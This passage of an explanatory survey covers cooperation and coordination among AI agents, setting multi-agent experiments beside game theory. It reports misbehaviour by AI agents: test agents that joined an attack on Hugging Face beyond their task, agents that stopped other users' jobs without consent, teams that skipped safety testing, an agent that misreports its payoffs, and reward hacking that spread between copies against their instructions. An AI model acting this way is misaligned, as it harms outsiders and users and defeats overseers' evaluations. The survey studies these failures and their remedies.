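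Helping teammates can also harm outsiders. Wu and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR, which evaluates AI models, attributed their participation partly to a tendency to help their peers.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

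In Paliskara and colleagues' study of a shared overnight budget, each agent worked for its own user and was not told to cooperate. The agents therefore had no shared goal, although the researchers scored each group by the total value of the jobs it finished.

The researchers compared three arrangements in 25 scenarios. In the first, a single agent, called the coordinator, hears from every user. In the other two, each user has an agent. These agents can exchange messages in a talking team but not in a silent team. The scores below are percentages of the highest value the budget allowed.

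| Model | Coordinator | Talking team | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

The gap exists partly because the agents' goals conflict. If each agent starts all its own user's jobs, the budget runs out with many jobs unfinished. In the researchers' analysis, spending on unfinished work was the factor most strongly associated with larger teams' low scores.

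But selfishness doesn't explain why so many agents did nothing, because an agent that never submits a job while budget remains fails its own user as well as the group. In Sonnet 5 teams that talked, 66% of agents took some action when the team had four members, compared with 10% when it had sixteen.

The agents also differed in how often they interfered with one another's jobs. In talking teams, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Stopping a trivial job to make room for an important one can be the right choice for a welfare-maximising agent, though the trivial job's owner may object.

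Adding a team lead helped the Claude teams considerably, and teams of every size did better with one. Paliskara and colleagues gave the lead no jobs of its own and told it to get the most value from the budget, which supplied the common objective that the other agents lacked. When they also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator.

Agents can manage without a lead if they share a ranking. In another environment, four users each want a software fix included before a deadline, but there is not enough testing capacity for all four. Teams whose agents talked to each other achieved about 80% of the best possible value, compared with more than 90% for coordinators. When told the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 agents reached about 97%, with or without a lead. That ranking provides the exchange rate between users' gains that agents need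 to maximise welfare.

#### When silence worked better

The third environment is a fully booked clinic. Urgent patients call during the morning, and booking one means moving a routine appointment. A run succeeds for an urgent patient if an agent books their appointment before the deadline and finds the displaced patient another time. In the teams, a separate agent handles each caller.

Silent teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for talking teams. With three of the other four models, silent teams also did at least as well as talking teams. Silent agents could still see the calendar and read and write shared patient notes, so they had most of the information they needed. The compute-budget teams had no such notes, which may be why silence hurt them much more.

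More information can also be harmful when agents' interests conflict. According to *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), agents in a public-goods game did best when they knew nothing about the others' contributions. When they could see the contributions, they mainly copied one another's low ones.

In the clinic, agents failed mainly by not acting on information they had. In scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the facts on 80% of the urgent patients whom the talking team failed. The team often booked these patients for a later day rather than move a routine appointment.

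Clear instructions prevented most of these failures. The researchers told agents to give every urgent patient an appointment that day, to act on information from any caller and to complete the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for talking teams of Opus 5 agents, and from 65.3% to 91.8% for those of Sonnet 5 agents. Both new rates were higher than the coordinators' rates of 84.3% and 74.2%, respectively.

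In the last environment, agents often acted before reading messages they had been sent. Groups of users order food or book accommodation together, and one user has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed runs, some agent had sent this request to the agent placing the order, but the recipient had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. When previously failed Opus 5 runs were repeated with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% when they were repeated without that change.

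### A shared goal with nobody in charge of it

Agents can neglect a goal even when the whole team shares it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running the same Claude model.

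The program was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. Reaching 95% requires catching at least 27 of them, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, even if the program treats nobody else.

With some models, teams caught far fewer cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. The second task was to recommend news while balancing popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. An operator therefore could not have used a model's general ability, or its performance on the other task,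 to predict how a team would behave.

A lower safety score usually came with lower costs, but the teams don't seem to have chosen this trade-off deliberately. Compared with single agents, teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it overlooked sick patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it.

Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Averaged across all five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the difference fell to about 4 points. That is only a statistical association, and it was weaker for the news recommender.

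Game theory partly explains this. Suppose one test of the finished program is worth 10 to the team, and each agent that runs it uses up 1. If the manager names a tester, the team gets 9. If eight identical programmers each decide at random whether to test, the team does best when each tests with a probability of about 0.28. The team then gets 7.0 on average, and nobody tests the program 7% of the time. There are eight equally good equilibria, one for each possible tester, and nothing determines which one the programmers reach.

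The agents are still partly at fault, because an agent that knew nobody else would test the program could raise the team's payoff by testing it. The researchers suggest that agents stay within their assigned parts because training teaches them to follow instructions closely, which is often sensible.

The remedies that worked best gave one agent a clear role. The manager appointed a programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. This combination brought teams close to single agents on the sepsis task with every model, and on the recommender with every model except Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained. Group chats, reviews by other agents, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not work reliably. You might expect that last result if the problem is that eight identical agents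 can't settle who should act.

The document seems to have made agents more cautious when writing their own parts, but unlike the lead, it did not make them test more often. All these teams used Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

### Reasoning models and public goods

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a public-goods game for fifteen rounds. The agents were not told to cooperate, so their choices show what a model does by default. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and the software multiplied the shared pot by 1.6. Agents could also choose to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another.

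If all seven agents are in the same group, each token contributed returns 0.23 to the contributor and gives the other six 1.37 between them. Leaving rewards and punishments aside, an agent should contribute only if the weight it puts on the others' payoffs is above 0.56.

The four models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of their agents contributed 5 or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, averaged 5.4 tokens, and 69% of its contributions were 5 or fewer. Other reasoning models fell in between. For example, o3-mini at its medium setting gave about 11 tokens and never free-rode. Two of the five reasoning configurations had only one run each. The prompts gave the agents no goal, so these results show which goals the models adopted for themselves and don't test whether they would have followed an instruction.

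Newer models also seem to respond to their own payoffs when nobody tells them what to maximise. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated in a harmony game, where cooperating is also best for the agent itself.

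But contributing is not always a sign of concern for the group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents can contribute towards a target to avoid a possible collective loss. Most models contributed about a fair share even when there was no risk of loss. These contributions were wasted, so neither a selfish agent nor a welfare-maximising one would have made them.

### Matching the failures to the theory

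An experiment can involve several failures at once, but one usually stands out.

| Experiment | Goal in the instructions | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues, o3 | The group's revenue | Indifference about helping |
| Yadav and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash | The group's revenue | Incompetence at asking |
| Wu and colleagues, unasked help | Its own work in a team | Incompetence at noticing |
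| Paliskara and colleagues, compute budget | Its own user's jobs | Payoffs not aligned |
| Paliskara and colleagues, group orders | Its own user's request | Incompetence at reading messages in time |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, sepsis | The team's two goals | Several equilibria |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | Payoffs not aligned |

These failures need different remedies. A small bonus can give an indifferent agent a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't settle which of eight willing programmers should test the program. Naming a tester does, just as giving agents different numbers solved the problem in Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment. Neither remedy helps an agent that never reads its messages.

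None of these experiments tests for Berge equilibrium. Yadav and colleagues' simulation would suit such a test well, because sharing information is the most helpful thing an agent can do for every other agent, whatever the rest do. Researchers could replay a run, keeping the actions of Ada's agent the same while the other nine send it everything they know, and check whether it completes more tasks.

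A group could meet Berge's condition and still do badly. The GPT-4.1-mini agents submitted only 11% of the tasks for which they had all the information. If an agent never submits its tasks, the others can't raise its revenue by sharing information, so Berge's condition holds for that agent however little they share.

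## Does mutual help survive an agent that does not help?

If Ben replaces his altruistic agent with a selfish one and Ada keeps hers, Ada gets 5 and Ben gets 25. Ada's agent will still cooperate, and so would a welfare-maximising agent, because cooperating is dominant for both kinds of agent.

Berge equilibrium does not protect against defection, because it ignores what an agent could gain for its own user by defecting. Once Ben's agent defects, the outcome is no longer a Berge equilibrium. Only Ben's agent could restore the equilibrium, and it has no reason to.

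### Helping only those who help

Ada would lose less with an agent that helps only helpers. In a single game with simultaneous choices, such an agent has to recognise a helper before it acts. If the game repeats, it can base its choice on what its partner did earlier. The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous action. Over ten rounds against an agent that always defects, tit-for-tat earns Ada 95, while an unconditional altruist earns her 50. Two tit-for-tat agents earn their users 200 each, as two altruists would. Agents can follow this rule without bargaining because it involves no offers.

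An agent can be more forgiving than this and still keep a selfish partner cooperating. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) describes an agent by two probabilities: p, that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and q, that it cooperates after its partner defected. The agent's degree of reciprocity is r = p − q. Suppose the game repeats indefinitely, and cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. Each time a selfish partner cooperates instead of defecting, it loses c and gets back r × b on average, so it gains by cooperating if r exceeds c/b. In Ada and Ben's game, this threshold is 5/15, or 1/3. An agent that always returned cooperation and forgave 60% of defections would have r = 0.4, so a selfish partner would still gain by cooperating. An unconditional altruist has r = 0, so a selfish partner always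 gains by defecting.

Selfish agents can even learn to reciprocate, but in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations they did so only when they learned at different speeds. Each of 2,500 agents played all the others and adjusted p and q in the direction that most improved its own payoff. When all the agents learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting. When their speeds varied, they settled on generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections, and their payoffs were close to the best possible. In both cases the agents first stopped forgiving. Whether cooperation then recovered depended on how many agents still reciprocated, and the slow learners kept reciprocating the longest.

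Recognition can replace repeated interaction if agents choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models agents that see one another's labels but not their preferences. In every stable outcome of the model, agents pair only with others that have the same label. If a label can include agents who seek out their own type and play efficiently with it, then all agents with that label play efficiently, because otherwise those agents would leave their partners and pair with each other. An altruist that must work with whoever shares its server can't leave its partners in this way.

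### Which dispositions survive competition

Suppose users copy whichever kind of assistant has earned its users the most. If pairs form at random and a share x of the agents cooperates, a cooperator earns 5 + 15x on average and a defector earns 10 + 15x. Defectors always earn 5 more, so cooperation dies out.

A disposition is *evolutionarily stable* against another if agents with the first earn strictly more material payoff on average than agents with the second whenever the second is rare enough. Cooperation is not stable in this sense when pairs form at random, but it can be if agents tend to meet others with the same disposition, which biologists and economists call assortative matching.

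*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) measures the tendency of agents to meet their own type with an index σ. When newcomers are very rare, σ is the probability that a newcomer meets another newcomer, while established agents almost always meet each other. At σ = 0 pairs form at random, and at σ = 1 each type meets only itself. A rare defector among cooperators earns 10 when it meets another defector and 25 when it meets a cooperator, for an average of 25 − 15σ. The cooperators earn 20, so the defector does worse than they do if σ is above 1/3. Kinship, geography and shared culture raise σ among people. It would also be high among AI agents if they dealt mostly with copies of themselves.

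Alger and Weibull then ask which preferences would survive if nobody could observe anyone else's. Their answer is a type they call *Homo moralis*, which maximises

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is the agent's own material payoff when it plays x and its partner plays y. The second term is what the agent would get if its partner also played x, which is the payoff a Kantian agent considers. The degree of morality, κ, runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a fully Kantian one. In Ada and Ben's game, *Homo moralis* cooperates if κ is above 1/3.

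The main theorem is that *Homo moralis* with κ = σ is evolutionarily stable against every type that would behave differently, provided that its best response is always unique. A rare newcomer that plays x in a population that plays y meets the established type with probability 1 − σ and its own type with probability σ, so it earns (1 − σ) × π(x, y) + σ × π(x, x) on average. *Homo moralis* with κ = σ maximises this same expression. A population of this type therefore already plays the strategy that would earn a newcomer the most, and a newcomer that plays anything else earns less.

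The earlier documentation example shows why partly Kantian agents can do better than both selfish and fully Kantian ones. *Homo moralis* contributes 1 + κ units of work, compared with 1 for a selfish agent and 2 for a fully Kantian one. If σ is 1/4, the stable contribution is 1.25. In a population that contributes this much, the residents earn about 1.72, a rare selfish newcomer earns 1.69 and a rare Kantian one earns 1.44. The selfish newcomer saves on effort, but a quarter of the time it meets another selfish agent. In a selfish population that earns 1.5, a rare newcomer that contributes 1.25 would earn 1.53.

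Selfishness is therefore stable when agents meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences. When σ is positive, selfishness is unstable in games where a selfish agent and *Homo moralis* with κ = σ would behave differently, as long as some possible newcomer would play the better strategy. In Ada and Ben's game, selfishness is unstable only if σ is above 1/3.

*Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) gives a counterexample to the theorem, in which a newcomer that randomises between two levels of effort slightly outperforms the residents. The paper repairs the theorem by restricting which newcomers can appear. A more serious problem is that the theorem covers only equilibria in which all agents of the same type make the same definite choice. If agents can randomise, *Homo moralis* with κ = σ can lose its stability, and the paper shows that any stable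 type must then act like an ordinary partial altruist, which adds σ times its partner's payoff to its own. *Homo moralis* also becomes unstable if paired agents can coordinate on different roles, but partial altruists do not. This difference matters in a task where only the greater of two efforts counts, because one agent should work while the other rests. In Ada and Ben's game, both types cooperate when σ is above 1/3.

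Newton (2017) shows that the *Homo moralis* result no longer holds if σ, the tendency to meet one's own kind, can itself evolve. Behaviour is then unstable if it is Pareto-inefficient or is not a Nash equilibrium of the material game. That would leave no stable behaviour in Ada and Ben's game, where the only Nash equilibrium is Pareto-inefficient.

#### When others can see an agent's preferences

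Partial altruism can also survive random matching if everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Bester and Güth (1994) found in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* that the result depends on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Actions are complements when more effort by one agent makes effort by the other more worthwhile, and substitutes when it makes the other's effort less worthwhile.

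For example, suppose Ada's and Ben's agents put efforts x and y into linked projects, and Ada's payoff is x(3 + y/2 − x). Ben's is the same with x and y swapped. Two selfish agents each choose an effort of 2 and earn 4. If each agent adds a third of the other's payoff to its own, both choose 2.25 and earn about 4.22. A selfish newcomer that meets one of these altruists earns only 4.18, because the altruist knows that its partner will work less and so works less too. Altruism raises an agent's own payoff here because the partner responds to it by working harder.

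Being known as an altruist has no such effect in Ada and Ben's original game, where a selfish partner gains 5 by defecting whatever the other agent does. Even with complements, the effect requires a partner that responds to what it knows. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds agents that commit to one action regardless of whom they meet, and altruistic preferences are no longer the only stable outcome. If complex strategies are also penalised, the selfish equilibrium action wins in any single game, because a fixed action is simpler than working out a best response. But across many different games, an agent needs a separate fixed action for each one, which increases the penalty. In the paper's simulations, a large enough penalty on such game-specific rules brought altruistic preferences back. This may favour altruism in general-purpose assistants,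 which face many kinds of task.

### Selection among language models

Tewolde and colleagues simulated this kind of competition between language models in *CoopEval*. Six models, instructed to maximise their own points, played four social dilemmas in every possible pairing or group. With nothing to support cooperation, five of the models defected almost every time. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public-goods game.

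The researchers then applied *replicator dynamics*, in which a model that earns more than average gains a larger share of the population and one that earns less loses share. This represents users moving to whichever model performs best. The scores below are average payoffs, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Support for cooperation | All six models equally common | After selection |
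|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without support, selection removed what little cooperation there was. GPT-4o scored −0.13 in the starting population, less than it would have scored if every model had defected, and selection eliminated it. With support, selection removed the models that defected when cooperating would have given them a higher score.

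Mediators and contracts fall outside the case of agents that do not bargain, because the agents proposed terms and voted on them. Repeated play requires no bargaining, and after selection it raised cooperation almost as much as mediators and contracts did, but only when partners stayed the same. When agents changed partners every round and could read each new partner's record, the average score was 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when they could also read the records of that partner's earlier partners. The models seldom rewarded a good record, and they cooperated less with an agent that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Language models may therefore be worse at helping only helpers when they must rely on reputation.

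These agents had selfish instructions, so the results describe the competition helpful agents would face, not how they would behave. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) varies group size and the mix of collective and selfish strategies. In a shared-resource game, Claude and GPT groups kept welfare high at every size when all agents used collective strategies. When most used selfish strategies, welfare fell as the group grew. However, the label "selfish" meant different things for different models. In a public-goods game, GPT groups with a selfish majority came close to the lowest possible welfare, while Gemini groups did well even when every strategy was selfish.

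### When one developer controls every agent

Competition of this kind requires an open population, in which users or rival developers can introduce a different agent and keep it if it earns them more. A developer that controls every agent can have them all cooperate, and nobody inside the system can then gain by switching to a selfish agent.

The developer could still bring the competition back by accident. Suppose it gives a selfish version of its assistant to 1% of users, and pairs form at random. Those users would get about 24.9 on average and everyone else about 19.9, so a test comparing the two groups would favour the selfish version. If the developer then gave that version to everyone, each user would get 10. To avoid this mistake, the developer would have to compare groups of users who deal only with each other.

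#### One agent that stops following the rule

A single developer also has to deal with faults. The mood-based learning rule leads a group to the highest total welfare in finite, interdependent games if every agent follows it. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) ask what happens if one agent does not.

If the agent that does not help acts at random, the others' payoffs keep changing for no reason they can detect. The others therefore stay discontent and never settle, and in the long run every joint choice comes up equally often.

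An agent that is stuck on one action can do as much damage, even if that action is helpful. Suppose Ada's agent always cooperates and Ben's agent follows the learning rule. Ben's agent will settle on defecting, because that earns it 25 instead of 20. If Ada's agent had also followed the rule, it would have become discontent and started acting at random, which would have unsettled Ben's agent. An agent that always cooperates never reacts this way, so it can lose out even to an agent whose designer meant it to maximise total welfare.

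A stuck agent can also lead one agent to harm another. In a three-agent example, once the third agent fixes its action, the first agent's payoff depends only on its own choice. The first agent then settles on the action that raises its own payoff by 0.1, although this lowers the second agent's payoff by 0.8.

Shah and Marden prove that no *completely uncoupled* rule (one that uses only an agent's own past actions and payoffs) can withstand a random or stuck agent in every finite interdependent game. For stuck agents, they modify the three-agent example by lowering the second agent's payoff at the best outcome, so that the first agent's other action becomes better for the group. The first agent sees the same payoffs from its own actions in both versions, so it can't tell them apart and can't make the right choice in both.

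The remaining results concern a deviant that acts in its own interest, so they matter mainly in open populations. Such an agent can follow the common rule but give it false payoffs. In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. The deviant records 0.8 as 0.9, 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.2 as 0.01. The recorded total is then 0.52 when both cooperate and 0.9 when only the deviant defects, so the group settles on the second outcome.

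Shah and Marden prove that for any completely uncoupled rule that always leads to the highest total payoff, there is a finite interdependent game in which some agent gains by switching to another rule. They suggest that communication or coordination may be necessary, since agents that see only their own payoffs cannot detect when another agent has switched. The theorem doesn't establish how common such games are.

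#### Bad behaviour that spreads

Copies of one model can also stop behaving well because of what they see other copies do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a programming task with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that tailored its code to pass the faulty test was *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

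Among agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced these early cheats to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

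In one experiment, rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the record cheated. They may have done so partly because the record showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted, so they also seem to have treated acceptance as permission.

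Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule. But in another experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record.

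This threat differs from exploitation because no selfish agent has to enter the group. Game theory usually treats an agent's disposition as fixed during play, but here it depended on what the agents had just read, even though the models' parameters did not change. The effect also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the experiments don't show whether agents would copy a teammate that withheld help or took too much of a shared budget.

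Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop cheating from spreading.
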